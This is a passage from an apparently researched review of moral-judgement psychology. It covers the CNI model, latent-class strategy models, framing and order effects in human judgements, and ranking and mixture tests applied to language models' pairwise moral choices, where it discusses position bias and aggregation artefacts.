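Another difficulty is the order of the tree. Gawronski and colleagues put consequences before norms, but they acknowledge that this order is arbitrary and that the reverse fits any data equally well. If norms come first, the four values in the table give $N = 0.28$ and $C = 0.42$ instead of $N = 0.40$ and $C = 0.30$. So the model cannot show whether norms or consequences influence a respondent more. It is more reliable for comparing groups, since 21 of the 24 comparisons led to the same conclusion about significance in either order.

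Gawronski and colleagues also note that the model's predictions differed significantly from the data in only two of 23 published studies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because fitting three parameters to four proportions leaves only one prediction to test. The prediction is that changing the stakes shifts acceptance of torture and acceptance of an attempt to stop it by the same amount, $C$. Individual scenarios can fail this test even if the average over scenarios passes. For example, across their eight original studies, changing the stakes shifted acceptance of torture by 45 to 60 percentage points, but acceptance of stopping it by only 12 to 36.

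Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested this assumption of equal effects, called invariance, more thoroughly in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*. They let participants skip a dilemma when undecided. Each of the four dilemma types then had three possible responses, giving eight independent proportions. That is enough to estimate a separate $C$ for each type, a separate $N$ for forbidden and required acts, and one parameter each for inaction and skipping. In two experiments, with 486 and 1,040 people, this version predicted the answers better than one that kept $C$ and $N$ constant.

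The norms had unequal effects, as Baron and Goodwin had argued, but in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, $N$ was 0.16 higher when the norm required action (95% interval 0.04 to 0.27). Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that people take the mention of a possible veto as a hint that the plan is wrong. They also found that $C$ was close to zero when stopping a plan would do more harm than good. In that case, a consequentialist has to judge it unacceptable to block the plan, and the double negative may confuse people. They did not test either explanation.

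The average parameters and their correlations with psychopathy and gender were roughly the same with and without the invariance assumption, so the earlier findings may well hold. But researchers cannot assume the results will also match in new data, and Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer recommend including the skip option in future studies.

### Sorting respondents by strategy

In a latent-mixture model, several hidden strategies or groups generate the answers, and the researcher estimates how likely each one is. In a latent-class model, which is one version of this, every respondent belongs to a single hidden group. The calculation starts from the likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed answers. For one respondent's answers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

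$$L = \sum_g \pi_g \prod_i P_g(x_i)$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of respondents in group $g$, and $P_g(x_i)$ is the probability that a member of that group gives answer $x_i$.

For example, respondents might answer three dilemmas like Anna's, in which keeping a promise means "no" and comparing outcomes means "yes". Half of them use each strategy, and everyone follows their strategy 90% of the time. The answers "yes, yes, no" then have a likelihood of $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$ for someone who compares outcomes and $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ for someone who keeps promises. Comparing outcomes is nine times as likely, so the model assigns it a probability of 90%. A dilemma on which the strategies agree would multiply both likelihoods by the same number and leave the 90% unchanged.

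This calculation assumes that people keep the same strategy. If a respondent instead picks one of the two at random for each dilemma, every answer has a probability of 50%, and any set of three answers has a likelihood of 0.125. The fixed-strategy model gives "yes, yes, no" a likelihood of $0.5 \times 0.081 + 0.5 \times 0.009 = 0.045$, so switching explains this respondent better. For someone who answers "yes" three times, the fixed-strategy model does better, at 0.365. Random guessing also gives any set of three answers a likelihood of 0.125, so researchers need dilemmas on which the strategies agree to distinguish switching from guessing. On those dilemmas, a switcher would give the shared answer 90% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time.

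If researchers do not know how many groups there are, they can compare models with different numbers of groups. Adding a group never makes the best possible fit worse, so they need a penalty for complexity. A common measure that includes one is the Akaike information criterion, $\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters, $L$ is the model's maximum likelihood, and lower values are better. Suppose models with one, two and three groups have 10, 21 and 32 parameters and log-likelihoods of −500, −480 and −475. Their AIC values are 1,020, 1,002 and 1,014, so researchers would choose the model with two groups.

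Choosing the number of groups also involves judgement. In *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees’ Strategy Differences during Testing*, Hauenstein, Embretson and Kim (2024) fitted latent-class models to the answers of 301 military recruits on a 30-item reasoning test. Adding a second group improved the fit significantly, and so did adding a third. They did not try a fourth because the improvements were getting less significant and the smallest group already had only 70 people. The model used only which items each recruit solved, but the groups also differed in speed, averaging about 21, 26 and 31 seconds per item. The fastest group scored lowest and did worse towards the end of the test. The difference in speed is independent evidence that the groups worked differently, though the fastest group may have lacked effort or ability rather than used another strategy.

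Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, specified the strategies beforehand and fitted their model to one person at a time. Their participants made 30 choices in each of three political domains: which immigrant to admit, which Senate primary candidate to vote for, and which climate policy to adopt. The options were profiles that differed on several attributes. The model had four candidate strategies:

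- *Weighted additive*: give each attribute a weight and choose the profile with the higher total.
- *Tally*: count the attributes on which each profile is better, without weighting them.
- *Take the best*: decide by the most important attribute on which the profiles differ.
- *Guessing*: choose at random.

To check whether the model could identify these strategies, Banavar and Bansak simulated people who used each one. The model identified take-the-best and tally almost perfectly when the simulated choices contained no errors, and 89% of the time when 10% of choices were random. With the same error rate, it identified weighted additive users who gave several attributes substantial weight only 72% of the time. It classified most guessers as tally users, so the real data probably contain more guessing than the results show.

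Different strategies can produce the same choices. If three attributes have weights of 5, 2 and 1, the first always outweighs the other two together, so adding up the weights leads to the same choice as looking only at the first attribute. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the other two together can outweigh the first, so the two strategies can lead to different choices. The same problem would arise with moral choices, where someone who weighs lives against promises but gives lives an enormous weight may make the same choices as someone who follows the rule "save lives first".

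Response times can help identify a strategy when choices alone cannot. People whom the model classified as weighted additive users took longest, followed by tally users, take-the-best users and guessers. When Banavar and Bansak gave the two profiles some attributes in common, response times changed significantly only in the take-the-best group. This fits the strategy, because its users have to consider another attribute when the profiles match on their favourite one. The result is good evidence that many of them ignore information, but it cannot confirm any one person's classification.

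Take-the-best was the most common classification in the first experiment, at 54% when the profiles differed on every attribute and 45% when they shared some. The best-fitting strategy changed between domains for 67% of people in the first condition and 76% in the second. Some of this apparent switching is probably error. If the model correctly classifies a take-the-best user 89% of the time in each domain, and its errors are independent, it will be right in all three domains only 70% of the time. For a weighted additive user at 72%, the figure is 37%. Many people who never switch strategies would therefore appear to do so. Someone could also use the weighted additive strategy throughout, but have one dominant concern about immigration and several balanced ones about climate policy. The model would then classify them as changing strategy when only their weights had changed.

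### Testing for one ranking or a mixture

Ranking models make no assumption about how a respondent reaches a verdict. They test only whether the choices could come from putting the options in order. Suppose someone repeatedly judges which of two wrongs is worse, choosing among cruelty ($x$), betrayal ($y$) and disrespect ($z$). Let $P(xy)$ be the probability of judging $x$ worse than $y$. Wasson and colleagues set out three models, which they then applied to language models:

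- The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking that the respondent follows at least half the time for every pair.
- The *high certainty model* requires a single ranking that the respondent follows at least 90% of the time for every pair.
- The *general random utility model* allows a mixture. The respondent draws a ranking at random for each judgement, always with the same probabilities, and answers according to it.

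A mixture cannot produce every set of choice probabilities. Any ranking that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ must also put $x$ above $z$. So $P(xz)$ is at least the probability of drawing a ranking that does both of the first two. Two events with probabilities $P(xy)$ and $P(yz)$ must occur together with a probability of at least $P(xy) + P(yz) - 1$. Therefore $P(xz) \geq P(xy) + P(yz) - 1$, which rearranges to the triangle inequality:

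$$P(xy) + P(yz) - P(xz) \leq 1$$

The inequality must hold for any options $x$, $y$ and $z$. With up to five options, inequalities of this form are enough to test for a mixture, but larger sets require additional inequalities.

| $P(xy)$, $P(yz)$, $P(xz)$ | Weak utility | High certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Fails | Fails | Fits |
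| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Fits | Fails | Fits |

Suppose a respondent always judges cruelty ($x$) worse than betrayal ($y$) and betrayal worse than disrespect ($z$), but judges cruelty worse than disrespect only half the time. The weak utility model fits these probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5, because the respondent follows the ranking $xyz$ at least half the time for every pair. A mixture of rankings does not fit, because the sum in the triangle inequality is 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. The first two probabilities require every ranking in the mixture to be $xyz$, so the respondent should always judge cruelty worse than disrespect.

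With probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the majority judgements form a cycle: cruelty is usually worse than betrayal, betrayal is usually worse than disrespect, and disrespect is usually worse than cruelty. No single ranking can produce this cycle, but a mixture of consistent rankings can. For example, the respondent might use $xyz$ 40% of the time and $yzx$, $zxy$ and $zyx$ 20% of the time each.

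In the 0.7 case, the respondent might have one ranking, $xyz$, and make the opposite choice by mistake 30% of the time. Or they might use $xyz$ 70% of the time and its reverse, $zyx$, the rest of the time. These tests cannot distinguish the two explanations because both give the same choice probabilities.

Passing the mixture test is also weak evidence of several strategies, because a single strategy with noise can pass it. If a respondent gives each wrong a fixed score and adds random noise to the scores before every judgement, the ranking can change from one judgement to the next. Failing the test rules out only a mixture with constant probabilities. A respondent who fails might still use one ranking for cases that involve cruelty and another for cases that do not, as van Baar and colleagues' opportunists followed different motives at different multipliers.

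Regenwetter and colleagues studied human moral judgement in this way, using pairs of short stories about violations of principles from Moral Foundations Theory. According to Wasson and colleagues, people's judgements satisfied transitivity, the requirement that someone who judges $x$ worse than $y$ and $y$ worse than $z$ also judges $x$ worse than $z$. Most people ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad.

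That ranking may partly reflect the stories rather than the principles. In similar stories that Wasson and colleagues used, human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level of severity. People might therefore be ranking a serious injury above a minor betrayal, rather than care above loyalty.

Human choice probabilities are also less certain than a language model's, because researchers must estimate them from repeated answers. Someone who judges cruelty worse than betrayal in 12 of 20 trials may have no preference, since a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. Small violations of a ranking model are therefore hard to detect in any one person, and pooling people's answers to gain precision may produce a pattern that no individual shows.

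## How far do wording and order change people's moral judgements?

Answers reveal a moral strategy only to the extent that they depend on a question's content rather than its wording. Changes in wording or order that leave the facts the same usually alter a minority of people's moral judgements, though in one well-known problem they alter about half. It is less clear whether people who change their answer also change their strategy.

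### How a framing experiment works

A framing effect occurs when wording or order changes a judgement although the morally relevant facts stay the same. Researchers test for one by writing two equivalent versions of a question. In a between-subjects design, each participant answers one version, chosen at random, so a large difference between the groups should be due to the version they saw. In a within-subjects design, each participant answers both versions, which also shows who changes their answer.

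The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of wording changing people's choices in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a certain programme and a risky one. One group reads that the certain programme will save 200 people, while the risky one has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under the certain programme, while the risky one has a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will. Both groups face the same options, because 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% of the first group chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of the second.

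The gap of 50 percentage points is the smallest share of people whose choice could have depended on the wording. If the 22% would have chosen the certain programme under either wording, 50% would have changed their choice. If none of them would have chosen it when reading about saving, 72% would have changed in one direction and 22% in the other, or 94% in total. A between-subjects experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

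### Are the two versions really equivalent?

McDonald and colleagues included an experiment in their review only if both wordings had the same expected outcome and two of them agreed to include it. They excluded experiments that changed the facts, such as the number of workers on a trolley track. These checks make the versions arithmetically equivalent, but readers may still understand them differently. Mandel, a critic of the usual interpretation, suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the certain programme sounds better in the first version, so it makes sense to choose it only there.

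An experiment in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) weakens Mandel's explanation. Each participant answered two problems, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown, with the "saved" wording in one and the "die" wording in the other. If people only read the numbers as minimums, they should give the same answers to a problem whether it comes first or second. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those that other people gave to the opposite wording. This doesn't rule out Mandel's explanation, since answering one problem may affect how people read the next.

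Other versions that are supposed to be equivalent may not be. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) reviews an experiment about a man called Jim who can save several people by shooting one. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought Jim had a duty to shoot, but only 19% thought so when the story said "you" instead of "Jim". Philosophers showed the reverse pattern, with 9% for Jim and 36% for "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

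People's answers also depend on which evaluative word the question uses. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, participants judged 15 short stories and were more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words have different meanings, so different answers aren't necessarily inconsistent. But the result is a reason not to compare percentages from experiments that asked different questions.

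### Saving, killing and the order of the cases

In the trolley dilemma where a bystander can divert the trolley, people are more likely to agree with diverting it when the question describes this as saving five people rather than killing one. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) reported this effect in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*. They also varied the order of the dilemmas, which affected answers in a series containing a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.

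Some philosophers replied to results like these that trained moral philosophers might do better than the public. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses this argument as the "expertise defence". Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups.

Their 2015 experiment gave philosophers a better chance to resist such effects. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar. Half also judged Push, in which someone pushes a person in front of the boxcar, and the rest judged Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person in front of it. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4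 as neutral.

| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Order had the largest effect on Switch, which people judged a point worse when it followed another case. As a result, 24% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. People who have just condemned pushing seem to judge switching more harshly to match, but approving of switching first changes their view of pushing much less.

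Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order effects did not shrink. Philosophers' order effects were not detectably smaller than other people's, although the experiment was large enough to detect a small difference. In the disease and meltdown problems, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, compared with 83% and 43% of non-philosophers. Philosophers who claimed expertise or stable opinions on these problems were no less affected by order and wording, but those groups were smaller, so the comparisons are less certain.

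Order may also affect which principles people endorse. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after judging the side-effect cases first, and 46% after judging the means cases first. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this difference; the figures were 59% and 62% respectively. If the earlier effect is real, a principle that someone states after judging a case may partly result from their verdict rather than cause it.

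### Acts and omissions

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Participants in experiments typically compare two cases with the same bad outcome. In one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's pairs from 2012, someone either snatches a life preserver from a drowning person or fails to offer that person their own. In figures Demaree-Cotton collected, 44% of non-academics rated the two as morally equal when the act came first, and 33% when the omission came first. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 38% and 17%. Most people in every group therefore judged the two cases differently, whatever the order.

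The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron found even larger order effects in 1996. In two comparisons, 80% and 66% of participants judged an act worse than an omission when they saw the omission first, but 50% and 39% did when they saw the act first. The direction of the effect varies, however. In another pair of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's cases, about taking oxygen from someone or not giving it, more non-academics rated the two as equal when the omission came first (37%) than when the act did (21%).

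Only the effect of order is clearly a framing effect here. Treating acts and omissions differently is an error only if the distinction does not matter morally. Consequentialists think it does not matter when the outcomes are equal, but many deontologists think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. As Baron and Goodwin argued about the CNI model, a preference for inaction can be part of a moral rule.

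### How large are the effects overall?

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive wordings such as "saved" with negative ones such as "die". In the between-subjects experiments, the average effect was $d = 0.50$, or half a standard deviation. If opinion is evenly divided overall, this is equivalent, by a standard conversion, to 61% of people approving an option under one wording and 39% under the other. The effect in the original disease experiment is much larger, at about $d = 1.2$ by the same conversion.

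The true average is probably smaller, because journals publish striking results more readily. Small experiments with weak effects were missing from the data, and many results lay just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues used a statistical procedure to fill in 93 missing results, the average fell to 0.22, which corresponds to 55% and 45%. The procedure assumes that missing experiments explain the uneven pattern in the data, so this figure is also uncertain.

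The average also depends heavily on the disease problem. In one comparison, 116 of 243 results came from the original problem and another 91 from modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton left it out of her review because it asks which programme people favour rather than which is morally right. The wording of an everyday question about promises or honesty may not have an effect of the same size.

### Do effects of this size make moral intuitions unreliable?

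The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, argues that the effects of wording and order count against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgements are justified without a supporting argument. If the same act seems right under one description and wrong under another, at least one of the judgements is mistaken. A way of judging that often leads to such mistakes is unreliable, so people should not trust its results without a supporting argument.

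Demaree-Cotton accepts that an intuition needs support if it is unreliable enough, but argues that framing effects are too small to show that intuitions are that unreliable. Across the experiments that found a significant effect, the share of people making a given judgement differed between versions by an average of about 20 percentage points. She infers that 80% of judgements would have been the same under either version. The other 20% is well below 45%, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unacceptable chance of error. She also expects smaller effects outside the laboratory, because the experiments use strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views.

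McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between two groups does not equal the probability that a random person's judgement depends on the wording. As the disease problem illustrates, the difference gives only the minimum probability, and Demaree-Cotton's estimate assumes that nobody changes in the unexpected direction. Several effects might also act on one judgement. If three independent effects each had a 20% chance of changing it, the chance of at least one doing so would be $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this possibility but notes that nobody had studied how such effects combine.

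The 20% figure is the share of people whose judgement depends on the wording, not the share of judgements that are wrong. Each of these people is right under one version and wrong under the other, so if both versions are equally common, framing alone makes 10% of all judgements wrong. People who give the same answer under both versions may also be wrong both times, so framing experiments can only set a lower limit on how often people are wrong.

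People may become more or less confident in a verdict even when the verdict stays the same. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that such changes in the strength of an intuition are a problem for moral philosophy in their own right. The evidence seems strong enough to justify distrusting untested intuitions about close, unfamiliar dilemmas, especially the disease problem and Switch, but it gives little reason to distrust the judgement that torturing a child is wrong.

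Whether wording influences everyone 20% of the time or 20% of people all the time matters more for questions about strategy. Demaree-Cotton notes that existing experiments could not tell these cases apart. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects designs alone cannot measure the extent of framing effects. They tested four types of effect within subjects and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

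### Judging in a foreign language

Several experiments have found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, cite an average effect of $d = 0.52$ for the footbridge dilemma but only 0.11 for diverting the trolley, where the interval includes zero.

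Researchers have proposed that using a foreign language weakens emotional reactions, makes moral norms harder to recall, or leads people to give consequences more weight. The CNI model can separate the last two, since trouble recalling norms should lower $N$ and a stronger focus on consequences should raise $C$. The effect could also come from a weaker preference for inaction, which would lower $I$.

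Nadarevic and colleagues tested these predictions in two experiments in which German speakers read dilemmas in German or English. Neither experiment reproduced the foreign-language effect, and language did not reliably affect any of the three parameters. The first experiment was too small to rule out the earlier footbridge result. With the planned 80 participants, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.65 in a single dilemma, but only 64 remained after exclusions.

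In 2019, Białek and colleagues had Polish speakers read dilemmas in Polish or one of four foreign languages. They also found no increase in sacrificial choices in the foreign languages, but both $C$ and $N$ were lower. People may care less about morality in a foreign language, or, as Nadarevic and colleagues suggest, they may have understood less and answered more randomly.

The CNI example from the previous section shows how this could work. Suppose a fifth of answers become coin flips. The chance of accepting torture in the standard dilemma stays at 51%, but $C$ falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and $N$ from 0.40 to 0.29. These are the changes that Białek and colleagues found, even though everyone in the example who understands the question still uses the same strategy.

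### Would people give the same answer next week?

To interpret a within-subjects framing experiment, researchers need to know how often people change their answer when asked the same question twice. Suppose 20% of people give different verdicts on a "save" version one week and a "kill" version the next. If 15% would also change their verdict when the same version was repeated, most of the apparent framing effect is ordinary inconsistency. In a between-subjects experiment, random changes in both directions tend to cancel out, but the results don't show how many individuals are inconsistent.

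There is little evidence on this baseline. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, observes that researchers often treat stability as a signature feature of moral judgement but have rarely tested it. His study compares the stability of verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas with that of answers to two moral questionnaires. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, still describe the subject as relatively neglected.

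### What a framing effect reveals about strategy

Suppose one group reads that Anna can "protect other drivers" by warning the manager, and another reads that she can "betray her colleague" by doing so. In the first group, 50% say she may warn the manager, compared with 27% in the second. The word "betray" might lead some people to stop comparing outcomes and follow the rule about promises. It might instead lead everyone to give the promise more weight within the same comparison. Or it might change what people believe about the facts, for example by suggesting that the colleague is not very drunk.

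Varying the stakes helps distinguish a change of strategy from a change of weights. The table uses the same S-shaped response as the original example about Anna. In the row for weights, the word "betray" adds one unit to the weight of the promise. In the row for strategies, the word reduces the share of people who compare outcomes from 50% to 27%, while everyone else keeps the promise.

| What "betray" changes | Late for a meeting | Van | School bus |
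|---|---|---|---|
| Weights within one strategy | 5% → 2% | 50% → 27% | 95% → 88% |
| Share using each strategy | 0% → 0% | 50% → 27% | 50% → 27% |

The van case produces the same framing effect in both rows, so an experiment with only that case could not distinguish them. The school bus case can distinguish them, because its stakes are high enough to outweigh a promise that is given slightly more weight but make no difference to someone who follows the rule.

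Researchers can test whether the wording changed people's understanding by asking how drunk they think the colleague is and how likely a crash seems. They can also state these facts explicitly in both versions. If the effect then disappears, a difference in understanding probably caused it. If people agree about the facts and still judge differently, the wording probably changed how much weight they give each consideration or which reasoning strategy they use.

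The 2015 trolley results are only suggestive. If people use a single noisy strategy, their judgements should be easiest to influence when the considerations are nearly balanced, which fits the small effect on Push. But the overall averages for Switch (3.7) and Drop (4.5) were about equally close to neutral, and order affected Switch twice as much as Drop, so near-balance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. People may also be trying to treat similar cases alike, which would make their second rating depend on their first even if they used one strategy throughout.

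Researchers could get more direct evidence by giving the same people many dilemmas, at several levels of stakes and in both wordings, and repeating some unchanged. Most experiments do not allow this analysis. Of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, only 19 contributed results from within-subjects designs.

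## Do models' moral choices fit one ranking of values, a mixture of rankings, or neither?

Models' moral choices fit a single ranking of values more often than a mixture of rankings, and in many cases they fit neither. But position effects and averaging can produce a ranking that has little to do with values, and some sensible strategies fit no ranking.

### Sixty sets of choices

Wasson and colleagues built their test from seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each principle, they took six one-sentence stories that human raters had scored for wrongness and sorted them into six blocks from most to least severe. In the first block, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike (fairness), and a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty).

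Seven principles make 21 pairs per block, so the six blocks contain 126 pairs of stories. For each pair, a model read the stories as "Situation 1" and "Situation 2" and answered with the number of the one it judged morally worse. The researchers then swapped the order of the stories and asked again. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, with reasoning switched off. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the model's first token, rather than sampling answers, and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

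Five models, six blocks and two orders give 60 choice sets, each with 21 probabilities. Wasson and colleagues checked whether each set fitted one ranking (followed at least half the time on every pair), a decisive ranking (followed at least 90% of the time) or a mixture of rankings. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets fitted each of these.

| Model | One ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
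|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

In the detailed results, all 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted a single ranking, so no set needed a mixture to explain it. Another 23 fitted only a single ranking, and 24 fitted neither.

The choices are far from random. A model that favoured one story in each of the 21 pairs at random would produce a ranking about once in 416 sets, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible combinations of winners form a ranking. Of the 24 sets without a ranking, 15 came close, with a cycle in only one of the 35 possible groups of three principles. A cycle can depend on a near-tie, because the test counts 51% as a preference for one story and 49% as a preference for the other.

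### What happens when the stories swap places

The order of two stories does not affect which is worse, but in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, swapping them changed the ranking or, where no ranking fitted, the cycles that prevented one. In two of the other four combinations, both from GPT-5.2, the ranking stayed the same. In the remaining two, the same cycle appeared in both orders.

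The size of the change varied a lot. In GPT-5.2's first block, authority and sanctity merely exchanged places. In Grok's first block, the ranking almost turned upside down:

- *Original order, worst first*: liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty.
- *Swapped order, worst first*: loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty.

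The two rankings agree on only one of the 21 pairs, where both rank the violation of emotional care as worse than the violation of authority. In the other 20 pairs, Grok favoured the same position regardless of which story appeared there. Llama 4 and Gemini each did the same in 20 of 21 pairs in their fifth blocks.

All six of these sets still count as fitting a ranking, and Grok's swapped set passed all three tests. Position alone can produce this result. If the experimenter orders the stories in each pair by a fixed list, with physical care always before fairness, fairness before liberty, and so on, a model that always picks the first story will reproduce that list as a perfectly decisive ranking. After the swap, it will produce the reverse ranking, which is equally decisive.

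Wasson and colleagues do not report which principle came first in each pair, so it is unclear how many of the 36 rankings were affected by position. If a model always chose the first story and the order within each pair never changed, every block would give the same ranking. But the upside-down rankings of Grok, Llama 4 and Gemini differ from one another, so if position produced them, either the order changed or the preferred position depended on the pair. The researchers have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so others can investigate this.

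Buchanan and Foster argue that token probabilities reveal preferences only if the label on an option makes no difference, so a model that is indifferent between two options should give each label half the probability. In this experiment the first story was always "1" and the second always "2", so the results can't separate a preference for a position from a preference for a number. The models did meet another of Buchanan and Foster's conditions, keeping to the options on offer. On average, the two numbers together received at least 98% of the probability in every model.

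### How averaging creates a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four models appeared to have a ranking, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. These four also fitted a mixture. Gemini's average fitted a mixture too, although none of its 12 sets did. Only Llama 4's average still did not fit a mixture.

This is an artefact of aggregation. An invented case with three wrongs shows how it can arise. As before, $P(xy)$ is the probability of judging $x$ worse than $y$.

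| | $P(xy)$ | $P(yz)$ | $P(xz)$ | One ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Fails | Fails |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Fails | Fails |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Fits ($xyz$) | Fits |

In the first set, the model usually judges $x$ worse than $y$, $y$ worse than $z$, and $z$ worse than $x$. The second set contains the opposite cycle. Averaging the two sets cancels the cycles and leaves the ranking $xyz$, which describes neither set.

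Averaging can make a model pass the mixture test when it would otherwise fail, but not the reverse. If every set of probabilities fits a mixture, their average fits the average of those mixtures, but sets that do not fit may still have an average that does. For example, if a model always picks the first story, it picks each story in a pair 50% of the time on average over the two orders, which fits a mixture in which every possible ranking is equally likely.

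For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the model's pooled ranking matches none of its separate rankings. Wasson and colleagues say the same about GPT-5.2, but their detailed results include its pooled ranking twice, in both orders of the fourth block. GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is therefore a fair description of only some of its choices.

Averaging over the two orders is still useful because it cancels a constant preference for a position, and some of what remains may be a real response to the stories. That response need not be a ranking of values, however. The next table compares the pooled rankings with human raters' average wrongness ratings, on a five-point scale, of the six stories for each principle.

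| Principle | Average human rating | Rank for GPT-5.2 and Gemini | Rank for DeepSeek | Rank for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical care | 3.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sanctity | 3.13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Emotional care | 3.00 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Fairness | 2.97 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Ordering the principles by these ratings gives almost the same ranking as for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, with only emotional care and liberty swapped. As with people, the rankings may therefore reflect how severe the stories are rather than which principles they violate. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that unequal severity could affect their rankings of principles. It does not affect their tests of whether some ranking of the stories exists.

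### What a failed test rules out

Taken at face value, the 47 sets that failed the mixture test rule out both a mixture of rankings with constant probabilities and a single set of scores with random noise.

Some of these failures may be tiny, however. If the three probabilities are 0.999, 0.999 and 0.99, the sum in the triangle inequality is $0.999 + 0.999 - 0.99 = 1.008$. This exceeds the limit of 1, so the set fails, but changing each probability by 0.3 percentage points would make it pass. Any test of this kind needs a numerical tolerance for small misses, and the manuscript by Wasson and colleagues has an unfilled placeholder where that number should be.

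The problem affects at least some of the results. In its fourth block with the stories swapped, GPT-5.2 followed the same ranking as before the swap at least 90% of the time on every pair. These choices were among the most consistent in the study, yet they failed the mixture test. When every probability favours one ranking by at least 90%, the sum in the triangle inequality can be no higher than 1.1, so the choices can have exceeded the limit only slightly.

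The missing tolerance also makes it hard to compare models with people. Regenwetter and colleagues, whose human study provided the design, report in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025) that the answers of all 28 participants were consistent with both a single ranking and a mixture, while a decisive ranking did poorly. That looks much better than the models' 13 sets in 60, but small departures from a mixture are much harder to detect in one person's answers. A graded measure would be more informative than a pass or a fail. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two competing statistical models.

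A larger problem is that some clear strategies do not produce rankings. Suppose a respondent scores three wrongs for harm and for broken trust. If two wrongs differ by at least two points in harm, the respondent judges the more harmful one to be worse. Otherwise, the respondent judges the one that breaks more trust to be worse.

| Wrong | Harm | Broken trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shoving a stranger | 3 | 1 |
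| Tripping a colleague | 2 | 2 |
| Mocking a friend | 1 | 3 |

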